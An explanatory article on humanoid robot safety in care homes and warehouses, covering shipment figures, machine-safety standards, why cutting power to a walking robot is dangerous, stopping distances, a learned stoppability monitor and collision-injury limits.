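# Safety and reliability of humanoid robots in eldercare and warehouse work

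## What are humanoid robots, and where do they work among people today?

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine of roughly human size, with a torso, two arms, usually a head, and either legs or a wheeled base. Most industrial robots do one job in one place, such as painting car bodies or placing parts on a circuit board, and do it faster and more precisely than a person or a humanoid could. Makers of humanoids argue that because shelves, stairs, door handles and beds suit the human body, a machine with the same height and reach could do many different jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Warehouses and care homes are two of the places they have in mind. Both are full of people, and many of the people in care homes cannot move out of a robot's way.

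### The machine

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the work of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, which used a database of more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. The average robot in the database is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, about the build of a small adult. All but two makers, 1X and Clone, cover their robots in metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

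1X's NEO, a walking robot for private homes, differs greatly from that average. According to the maker's figures, listed by Mchunu (2026) in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, it is 1.68 m tall but weighs only 30 kg, and has a soft polymer lattice under a washable cover. It has seven joints in each arm, six in each leg, three in the neck and two in the spine, for a total of 31, excluding the fingers. Its 842 watt-hour battery lasts about four hours, which implies an average draw of about 210 watts.

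Cameras, and on some models a laser scanner, capture the robot's surroundings. An inertial sensor in the torso measures tilt and rotation, encoders measure the angle of every joint, and force sensors or motor currents show how hard the limbs are pushing. Touch sensing in the hands is newer. NEO's tendon-driven hands have both touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that a robot with good hands still needs reliable autonomy to do everyday chores.

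Legs matter more for safety than any of this. A wheeled robot with a low, heavy base normally stays upright when its motors stop. A walking robot is dynamically stable, which means it stays upright only while its motors and controller keep correcting its balance. Prather and Keller warn that a catastrophic failure could drop 60 kg or more onto a toddler or an old person. The word "humanoid" covers both kinds of robot. For instance, the market analysts at Counterpoint Research (2026) include the S1, a two-armed machine on wheels from the Chinese maker Galbot, in their account of the humanoid market.

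### The layers of control

A humanoid robot runs several layers of software at once, at different rates. The lowest layer, the balance controller, reads the tilt and joint sensors and adjusts the motors, typically hundreds of times a second, because an upright body starts to topple within a fraction of a second. The next layer consists of learned movement policies, which are neural networks that turn a command such as "walk forward at half a metre per second" into a target position for each joint. Engineers train them mostly in simulation, by trial and error. On many newer robots, a learned policy also controls balance, so the two layers are no longer clearly separate.

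A vision-language-action model usually controls the arms and hands. This neural network turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. It learns largely from recorded demonstrations, many of them made through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. According to Counterpoint Research, makers have begun to combine these models with "world models", which predict how a scene will change during a long task.

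A task planner breaks a job into steps: go to the shelf, pick up the bin, carry it to the conveyor, put it down. Fleet software divides the jobs among many robots, sends them to charge and takes orders from the warehouse's stock system.

The kind of accident depends on the layer where the fault starts. If the balance controller fails, the robot falls. If the vision-language-action model mistakes a hand for a towel, the layers below carry out the wrong movement smoothly and keep the robot balanced. Safety engineers therefore prefer to run protective actions, such as stopping, on a separate, much simpler controller that can override everything else.

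### Reliability, safety and the grades of protection

Reliability means that a robot does its task, and safety means that it does not hurt anyone. A robot can have either without the other. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that robots from AgiBot, a Shanghai maker, distinguish good products from faulty ones on a factory line with a 100 percent success rate. A robot could be that reliable and still swing an arm into a technician who leans across the bench, if its sensors don't detect the technician. A robot that drops every second box behind a locked fence is too unreliable to be useful, but the fence keeps people from getting hurt.

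Safety and reliability are harder to separate in care work, because a robot that breaks down while lifting someone from a bed can also injure that person.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm or a body that can fall. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. A robot that might topple is the same hazard in an empty hall as in a crowded corridor, but the risk is far higher in the corridor. A safety function is a specific protective action, such as stopping when a person enters a zone. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when a hazard arises.

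Two international standards grade how dependable a safety function must be. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Both scales are based on PFHD, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves people without the safety function's protection.

| PFHD (per hour) | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
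| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

Even low failure rates add up across a fleet. Suppose a thousand robots each run for 4,000 hours a year, and the function that stops them near people only just meets PL d, with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The fleet would have about four of these failures a year. If the function only just met PL e, there would be one every two and a half years. A failure could injure someone only if a person were in the way at the time.

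A designer chooses the level with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Where the injury could be serious and people are often close by, the graph gives PL d if they could probably get clear and PL e if they could not. The same machine may therefore need a different level around a nimble warehouse worker than around a care-home resident with a walking frame. PFHD covers only breakdowns in the protective system, such as a dead sensor or a stuck relay, and not how often a working camera and neural network miss a person lying on the floor.

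### Where humanoids stand in December 2026

Nobody has an exact count of the world's humanoid robots. Counterpoint Research estimated that companies shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two other totals, 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a figure of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. Counterpoint estimated more than 16,000 shipments from July to September, bringing its total for the year to more than 38,000. Many of these estimates rely on what companies report about themselves, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

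The table shows Counterpoint's figures by maker. The third-quarter unit numbers are approximate, calculated from each maker's share of 16,000.

| Maker | Shipped, January to June | Share, July to September | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 28.8% (4,600) | theme parks, visitor guidance, performances, some factory lines |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 26.1% (4,200) | research, education, entertainment |
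| UBTech | about 1,000 | 19.8% (3,200) | car and electronics factories, reception work |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5.0% (800) | pharmacies and shops |
| Booster Robotics | not in top five | 5.3% (850) | developers, education, competitions |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | not in top five | training-data centres |

All six are Chinese. American makers ship far fewer robots. Fortune (2026) reported that Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer of the more than 13,000 humanoids that the research firm Omdia counted for 2025.

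In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of these robots went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, rather than the work their makers advertise. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Out of 22,000 robots, that is roughly 2,900 for factories and 1,100 for warehouses. Counterpoint's published breakdown has no category for care homes or private homes, and all the uses it does not name make up at most about 3%. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in October that the humanoids actually working number in the low thousands, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

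Humanoid robots are in routine use, mainly in shops and entertainment venues. INFOX.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), citing Counterpoint, reports that Galbot's project with the delivery company Meituan, in which robots handle goods in pharmacies, has moved from pilot to regular operation. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

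The use of humanoid robots in factories and warehouses is harder to judge. AgiBot's president for Europe and the Americas says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, and the company says its first workstation took four months to bring into service but each copy took only one to two weeks. Copying a workstation shows that a robot can repeat a task in a layout engineers have already prepared, not that it can do general-purpose work. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint describes industrial, warehouse and logistics use as still mostly experimental and expects clearer growth in the first half of 2027. Some customers do pay for the robots' work. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the warehouse robot Digit, lists the logistics company GXO among its customers.

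Humanoids in care homes are still at the pilot stage. The Japanese start-up donut robotics and Charm Care, which runs private homes for older people, have experimented together since July 2026, and Charm Care is buying ¥300 million of the start-up's shares, according to a company announcement in APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a trial at a Nagoya hospital in which the D1, a wheeled humanoid, carried dishes on a tray. In China, two ministries opened a pilot programme in 2025 for eldercare robots of all shapes, not just humanoids.

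The devices Japanese care homes use every day are much simpler than humanoids. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of residential facilities use bed sensors daily, but only 9.1% use a device that helps staff move a person, even though transfer devices attract larger subsidies. The limited use of purpose-built lifting aids suggests that humanoids that lift people are far from becoming routine.

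Private buyers can already order a humanoid. Unitree sells its smallest model from $4,900, though its customers are mostly laboratories, schools and entertainers. 1X's NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, is the clearest attempt at a household helper. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X planned to put NEO into American homes at the end of 2026, at first with human operators in control. In October it was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

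Makers' forecasts deserve more caution than any of these figures. In July, AgiBot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 units in 2026. By the end of September it had shipped about 14,300, according to Counterpoint's counts.

### Three ways of sharing space

Shipment figures don't show how close robots get to people. Robots work around people in three basic arrangements, and each requires more of the robot than the one before.

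In a work cell, barriers or sensors close off the area where the robot works, separating it from people. The main safety function stops the robot if a gate opens or someone crosses a light beam. Prather and Keller call the rules for such cells mature and well defined. Most industrial robots work this way, and so did every Digit before the Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026 for work without barriers.

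Agility calls this goal "cooperative safety", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot works in the same space as people, without barriers, but keeps a safe distance from them. Without barriers, it has to detect people approaching from any direction and stop in time. Designers of protective equipment commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If a robot needs one second to detect a person and stop, it must begin to react while that person is at least 1.6 metres away, plus the distance the robot travels in that second.

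In collaborative operation, people and robots work so closely that contact is expected, so the robot must limit its force. Small collaborative arms already work this way. Prather and Keller observe that this approach suits humanoids poorly because they can tip over and hurt someone they were not touching. The current collaborative standard does not cover helping an old person out of bed, which involves holding and supporting their body. Folding laundry and carrying dishes, by contrast, require no contact with a resident. Prather told Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, that new standards would take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean between March 2027 and September 2028.

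## Why is it dangerous to cut the power to a walking robot?

A robot's most important protective action is to stop when someone gets too close, whether it works behind a fence or in the same aisle as people. The surest way to stop most machines is to cut the power. But a walking robot falls over without power, so it has to keep its motors and balance controller running while it stops. That makes the stop slower and much harder to certify.

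### How ordinary machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to safe control systems from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), matches each category to a function that manufacturers build into motor drives.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function | Used for emergency stops |
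|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Safe torque off | yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 | yes |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and power stays on | Safe stop 2 | no |

Suppliers differ slightly on how firmly they reject category 2 for stopping in danger. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out, while Motor Control Warehouse, which sells motor drives, describes it as not usually suitable.

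Engineers like cutting the power because little can go wrong with it. A software error can't restart a motor that has no current, and a broken wire or a crashed computer can cut the power just as the stop button does. Once the machine is still, it needs no energy or computation to stay that way. A machine that becomes safe when it loses power is called fail-passive.

Some ordinary machines, such as lifts and vertical presses, aren't fail-passive by nature because they can drop their load when the power fails. Designers solve this with a brake that springs shut without power, or a valve that traps the fluid in a hydraulic cylinder. Since 2023, the performance-level standard ISO 13849-1 has required designers to specify how the machine behaves when it loses energy, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

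### Why a biped cannot simply switch off

Cutting the power to a walking robot can make it fall, even if its joints have brakes. If the brakes lock every joint at once, the robot stays up only if its weight is over its feet and it has no momentum. In the middle of a stride, neither may be true. Without brakes, the knees and hips fold. An object dropped from 0.9 m, roughly the height of an average humanoid's centre of mass, hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. Friction in the gears slows a collapsing robot somewhat, but people nearby can't count on having much longer to get out of the way.

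Ding, Cui and two colleagues at Siemens (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Machine safety standards treat a machine without power as safe, but the safe state of a walking robot is a stable posture that its controller has to keep holding. Engineers call such a state a minimum risk condition, a term from car safety, where it can mean pulling over.

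A faster protective stop makes a conveyor safer, but it can make a humanoid fall. If the robot brakes too hard, it can pitch forward further than its balance controller can correct.

The time a stop takes also depends on where the robot is in its stride. Walking researchers often use a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on top of a massless leg. In this model the robot can come to rest only if it puts a foot on the capture point, which lies ahead of the centre of mass by a distance of

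v × √(h/g)

where v is the forward speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot walking at 0.5 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, this is 0.5 × √(0.9/9.81), or about 15 cm.

When both feet are on the ground, one in front of the other, the capture point usually lies between them and the robot can brake immediately. When one foot is in the air, the capture point may lie beyond the toes of the other foot, and the robot then has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues conclude that designers have to base safety distances on the slower, mid-step stop, because a person may approach at any moment.

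A software crash, a dead sensor, an empty battery or a hard shove can still make the robot fall after it has come to a standstill. Because the robot needs power to stay balanced, its stop is also hard to classify. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to category 1, but leave the question open because they haven't established when, if ever, the power goes off. While the robot stands balanced under power, its halt fits the definition of category 2, the one category that engineers avoid for emergencies. To reach category 1, the robot would have to sit, kneel or lean on a support before switching off. That takes more time, and the robot may have nowhere to do it on a staircase or while carrying a person.

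### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues built a work cell to find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods could assess. In it, a Unitree G1 humanoid walks between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and putting down a one-inch cube. The cell measures about 3 m by 1.5 m. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain (a row of infrared beams) guards the open side.

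The safety function has three parts: detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain and an emergency-stop button provide detection. A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, evaluates their signals and determines when the robot must stop. The reaction begins when the controller sends a wireless message using PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds sequence numbers, error checks and a time limit to ordinary network traffic. Software on the robot then signals the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot also stops if no valid message arrives within the time limit. It can't start again until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed this on a screen.

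The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it near obstacles. The team left the scanner out of the safety argument because nobody has established how dependable it is.

For comparison, the team used a published Siemens emergency-stop design that cuts the power to an ordinary machine with two contactors (heavy-duty switches). The table shows the design's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), calculated under each of the two standards, and what replaces each of its parts in the humanoid cell.

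| Part | Ordinary machine | PFHD, ISO 13849-1 | PFHD, IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | light curtain and button |
| Evaluation | safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | safety controller |
| Reaction | two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | wireless link, receiving software, balance controller |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | unknown |

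Both totals meet PL e and SIL 3, the highest grades for machinery. The humanoid cell has no total because nobody has a failure rate for its reaction part. The G1's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware, without the duplication and self-checking of a safety controller. The balance controller is the maker's own software, and nobody outside the company knows how often it fails or how many of its faults it detects. No standard yet describes how a balancing robot should stop, so there is also nothing to certify it against.

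The team narrowed the gap by running standard industrial control software on the robot, alongside the balance controller. The stop message therefore travels by well-understood methods almost all the way. The handover to the balance controller and the halt that follows are not yet covered by those methods.

The cell's detection system also falls short of the team's target of PL e. The paper lists the light curtain's part number, and SICK's data sheet for that model, *C2C-SA10530A10000* (2025), rates it only PL c and SIL 1. Its PFHD of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ would be low enough for PL e, but a performance level also depends on how a device is built and how well it detects its own faults. SICK's product overview, *deTec* (2026), includes a version rated PL e and SIL 3, so this shortfall is easy to fix, but no balance controller with that rating is available to buy.

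Ding and colleagues also worked out how long each step of a stop takes.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms | settings |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, limit 192 ms | measured, limit from settings |
| Robot receives the message | 5–20 ms | measured |
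| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | measured on video |

In the worst case, stopping takes about 1.1 seconds, nearly 90% of which is the robot's own halt. This assumes the wireless message takes 39 ms. If the message takes the full 192 ms that the time limit allows, the worst case rises to 1.27 seconds.

The paper reports results only for stops after a loss of communication. The team broke the connection in four ways: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the network cable and halted the safety controller. They tested each method three times while the robot was moving. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling.

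This is encouraging, but twelve trials are very few. A robot that fell in one of every five such stops would have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve. The team also planned trials in which someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking, picking up the cube or putting it down. It had not reported any results from these trials by August 2026.

### How much room a stop needs

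A slow stop is safe if people are far enough away when it begins. The standard ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate this distance, and Ding and colleagues use the formula from its older edition:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the hazard. K is a person's approach speed, which the standard fixes at 1,600 mm/s for walking. T is the time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain reacts, and equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. For the curtain in the Siemens cell, d is 30 mm. With T at 1.1 seconds,

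S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 1,760 + 128 = 1,888 mm

or about 1.9 m. This assumes that the hazard stays where it is. A robot walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s could cover another 0.55 m in 1.1 seconds, for a total of roughly 2.4 m.

| Time to standstill | Person walks | Reach | Robot walks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s (quickest halt, other steps at their usual slowest) | 0.67 m | 0.13 m | 0.21 m | 1.0 m |
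| 1.1 s (worst case according to Ding and colleagues) | 1.76 m | 0.13 m | 0.55 m | 2.4 m |
| 1.27 s (wireless message at its time limit) | 2.03 m | 0.13 m | 0.64 m | 2.8 m |

The robot's share is a little too high because the robot slows down as it stops. If it braked evenly during the last second, it would advance about 0.3 m, and the total in the middle row would drop to 2.2 m.

The Siemens cell is small compared with these distances. If the light curtain ran along one of the 3 m sides, no point inside would be more than 1.5 m from it. The curtain would have to stand at least 0.9 m outside the cell, and even then it would protect people only from a robot at the far edge. If the curtain ran along one of the 1.5 m sides, only the last 0.6 m of the cell would be far enough away. Ding and colleagues suggest restricting where and how fast the robot walks, but this helps only up to a point because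 the person covers most of the distance. Even if the robot never stepped towards the curtain, the separation would have to be 1.9 m, because the robot might still be moving its arms or losing its balance for the whole 1.1 seconds.

The current edition of the standard, BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024), lists a calculation for mobile equipment among its main changes. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the calculation adds one term for the machine's own movement and another for uncertainties such as measurement error and brake wear. A designer using the new edition would therefore start from something like the figures above and add a margin.

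Without a light curtain, the robot has to keep this distance from people wherever it goes. A humanoid that needs 2.4 m to stop safely can't walk past someone in a corridor 2 m wide. It would have to stop and wait whenever anyone approached, or be able to stop much faster.

The calculation also assumes that the stop succeeds. The ISO standard does not cover falls due to gravity, people under 14, or anyone who approaches by running, jumping or falling. The calculation therefore leaves out a care-home resident who stumbles towards a robot and a robot that topples while trying to stop. A robot of average height that fell stiffly forward would land with its head about 1.6 m from its feet.

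### Predicting whether a stop will work

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens trained a neural network to predict when it is unsafe to stop a robot. They also used a Unitree G1, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it across a work area and put it down.

They start from a fixed fallback controller, a program that takes over when someone triggers an emergency stop and tries to bring the robot to a standing posture with both feet on the ground. The robot's state, x, includes the positions and speeds of its joints. For each state they define the probability that the fallback succeeds:

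V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the standing posture within the time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way, if the fallback starts in state x)

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. Mathematicians call this a reach-avoid problem because the robot has to reach one set of states while avoiding another. Whether a state is stoppable depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot, so a better controller makes more states stoppable.

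Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and finding it by experiment would mean letting an expensive robot fall thousands of times, so the team used a simulator. They recorded the robot doing its task, loaded states from the recording into the simulator, started the fallback from each one and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to what happened. They then trained the network to predict the label from the state.

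The robot can easily stop from most states in normal work, and the network learns little from them. The team therefore trained it in rounds. After each round, they checked where its predictions were worst, then took many samples from those parts of the task and few from the rest in the next round. After 17 rounds, this method had needed about 40% fewer samples than sampling evenly from the same 54 runs and had reached similar accuracy.

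| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, after 17 rounds | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, floor with more grip | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, middle threshold | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| Real robot, five runs kept out of training | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The rows come from several differently trained networks, so small differences between them mean little. On the real robot, the network missed about one in 17 unsafe states and raised a false alarm in three in ten safe ones. Both figures are weakly supported because they come from five runs of a single task. The team also labelled the data in the simulator, so the 94.1% measures how well the network agrees with simulated stops, not how often it would have prevented a real accident.

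The network also learned less about falling than its purpose suggests, because most of the unsafe states occurred while the robot was standing still to pick up or put down the object. In those cases, the fallback controller, which has no information about its surroundings, swung an arm into something. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the robot began to trip over the edges of its feet as it stopped, and the network failed to detect a quarter of the unsafe states. Grip can also vary within a care home, which may have vinyl, carpet and a wet bathroom floor within a few metres of each other.

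Recognising more than 99% of unsafe states at the most cautious threshold doesn't show that the monitor can meet SIL 2, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it does. SIL 2 for machinery means fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, which is generous to the monitor because roughly 30% of the states in the team's simulations were unsafe. A monitor that missed 0.62% of them would fail about 6 × 10⁻³ times an hour, some 6,000 times the limit. The 99% may come from a different scale in the general standard IEC 61508, which allows SIL 2 functions to fail up to once in a hundred demands. That scale is for functions needed less than once a year, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants.

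A SIL also covers systematic faults, which are built into a design rather than caused by wear or chance. A network that misjudges a certain posture will misjudge it every time, on every robot that runs the same software. Engineers control such faults through careful specification, development and testing. DGUV points out that the rules in ISO 13849-1 for doing this with software include nothing specific to artificial intelligence.

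At the threshold that gives the 99% figure, the monitor also misjudges 38% of safe states, so the robot would keep stopping for no reason. Staff would be tempted to switch the monitor off, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise that temptation. Recognising an unsafe state also does not make the robot safe, because an unsafe state is by definition one from which the fallback is likely to fail. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm earlier, while the robot can still stop.

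Three of the Siemens engineers who worked on the monitor, Ding, Cui and Wang, were more cautious in August, five months later. In their paper on the test cell, they write that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide the failure rate and fault detection figures that certification needs. Their view fits the results better. The monitor could be useful as an extra safeguard, for instance by delaying a non-urgent stop until the robot's arm is clear of the conveyor.

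### How dependable fall prevention would have to be

Since the safe state depends on balance, designers could treat staying upright as a safety function and use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 to find the performance level it needs. In that graph, an injury is serious if it is normally permanent or fatal, and exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there.

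The third factor, avoidance, is the easiest to assess for a falling robot. Under the 2023 edition, avoidance counts as scarcely possible if the danger develops too fast, there is no room to get away, or the person can't perceive it, and a fall may meet all three conditions.

David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, has published a similar analysis. It appeared on the company's website as *Beyond human imitation* and in Automation World in February 2026 as *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation*. Brandt rates people's exposure to the hazard as high and says they often cannot avoid it, for instance when the robot falls on someone from behind. He concludes that fall prevention needs at least PL c in controlled settings, where people wear protective shoes and there are no children or stairs, and PL e in more complex ones.

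Universal Robots' arms compete with humanoids for factory work, and Brandt argues that purpose-built machines are the better choice, so he has an interest in a demanding result. But his use of the graph is sound, and his most debatable assumption, that a robot of 30 kg or more may cause only slight injuries in a controlled setting, makes the result less demanding. The graph gives the following levels for the places where humanoids might work.

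| Setting | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adults in protective shoes, if only slight injuries are likely | slight | frequent | scarcely possible | c |
| Closed-off area that staff enter briefly a few times a day | serious | seldom | scarcely possible | d |
| Warehouse aisle that staff use all day | serious | frequent | scarcely possible | e |
| Care-home corridor or bedroom | serious | frequent | scarcely possible | e |

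A worker in the warehouse aisle may have their back turned, so a designer can't justify PL d on the grounds that an alert worker facing the robot might jump clear. The standard does let designers go down one level if a dangerous event is unlikely, provided they justify and document it. One accepted justification is a good accident record on comparable machines with the same safety concept, but humanoids that walk among people are too new to have one.

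PL e is very hard for a balancing robot to meet. In DGUV's method, the failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the rates of all the parts it needs, including every motor drive whose failure could hurt someone. If the failure of any one of the twelve leg joints in 1X's NEO could make the robot fall, their combined failure rate would have to stay below the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per joint. The limit for each joint would be even lower in practice, because the tilt sensor, computer, battery and balance software count toward the same total.

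Balance also has to work all the time, because a walking robot falls as soon as its balance fails. If the light curtain on an ordinary machine fails, by contrast, nobody gets hurt unless someone walks in before a technician repairs it.

Brandt writes that few humanoid makers, if any, publish credible figures on stability. Some have safety certificates. In September 2026 the testing company TÜV Rheinland gave AgiBot's A3 Ultra a certificate of functional safety compliance, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Such a certificate applies to particular safety functions, which might include an emergency-stop circuit or a speed limit, so a buyer would need to ask whether it covers staying upright, and at what performance level. ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for robots that can lose their balance, is still in preparation.

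Designers can also lower the level that the risk graph requires by making the robot less harmful when it falls. If a fall could cause only slight injuries, the required level for a busy corridor drops from PL e to PL c, which allows about thirty times as many failures. This is the main safety argument for light, soft robots such as NEO, and it depends on how badly a falling robot would hurt the person underneath.

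## How badly can a humanoid robot injure someone?

A humanoid of average size releases about 520 joules when it falls over. The safety limits for a robot arm that bumps into someone's chest allow about 1.6 joules. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the limit marks the start of pain rather than of serious injury, and much of the energy in a fall never reaches the person. But the gap is wide enough that a fall could plausibly maim or kill. Published measurements of humanoid falls are scarce, so it is unclear how likely that is.

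A humanoid can also hit someone with an arm, knock them over, trap their fingers, drop a load on them or catch fire.

### Where the contact limits come from

The limits date from 2016, when the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robot arms that work in contact with people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 includes them unchanged in an annex.

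The specification limits force, to protect against heavy blows and squeezes, and pressure (force divided by contact area), to protect against edges and points. A 140 N push produces a pressure of 14 N/cm² through a 10 cm² pad, but 280 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² edge. Both limits are twice as high for contact lasting less than half a second, because flesh tolerates short loads better.

Much of the evidence comes from researchers at the University of Mainz, who pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, designers use either this pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise, as their limit.

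These limits are uncertain because the Mainz tests covered only slow pressing, and other limits came from a literature survey and estimated factors. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues call most of the limits preliminary. Researchers have since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and a DGUV project report presents the resulting limits as replacements for the existing ones. The standards committees have the results but have not yet adopted them.

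### From force to speed

A robot can control its speed more easily than the force of a collision, so the specification includes a formula that converts one into the other. The formula treats the robot and the body part as masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh.

The robot arrives at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed, m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). By then the spring has absorbed the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

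E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, the limit for a short impact is 280 N, the stiffness is 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and the body mass is 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and

v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

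E = 280² / (2 × 25,000) = 1.6 J

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for several body regions. The last two columns of the table give the formula's results for these values, again for a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg.

| Body region | Force limit, lasting / short | Stiffness | Body mass | Top speed | Energy |
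|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back and shoulders | 210 / 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.79 m/s | 2.5 J |
| Chest | 140 / 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 1.6 J |
| Abdomen | 110 / 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.78 m/s | 2.4 J |
| Pelvis | 180 / 360 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 2.6 J |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 / 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s | 1.3 J |
| Hand and fingers | 140 / 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.5 J |

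A person's hand can withstand a faster blow than any other part of the body because it is light and moves out of the way. It loses this advantage if the robot pins it against a table.

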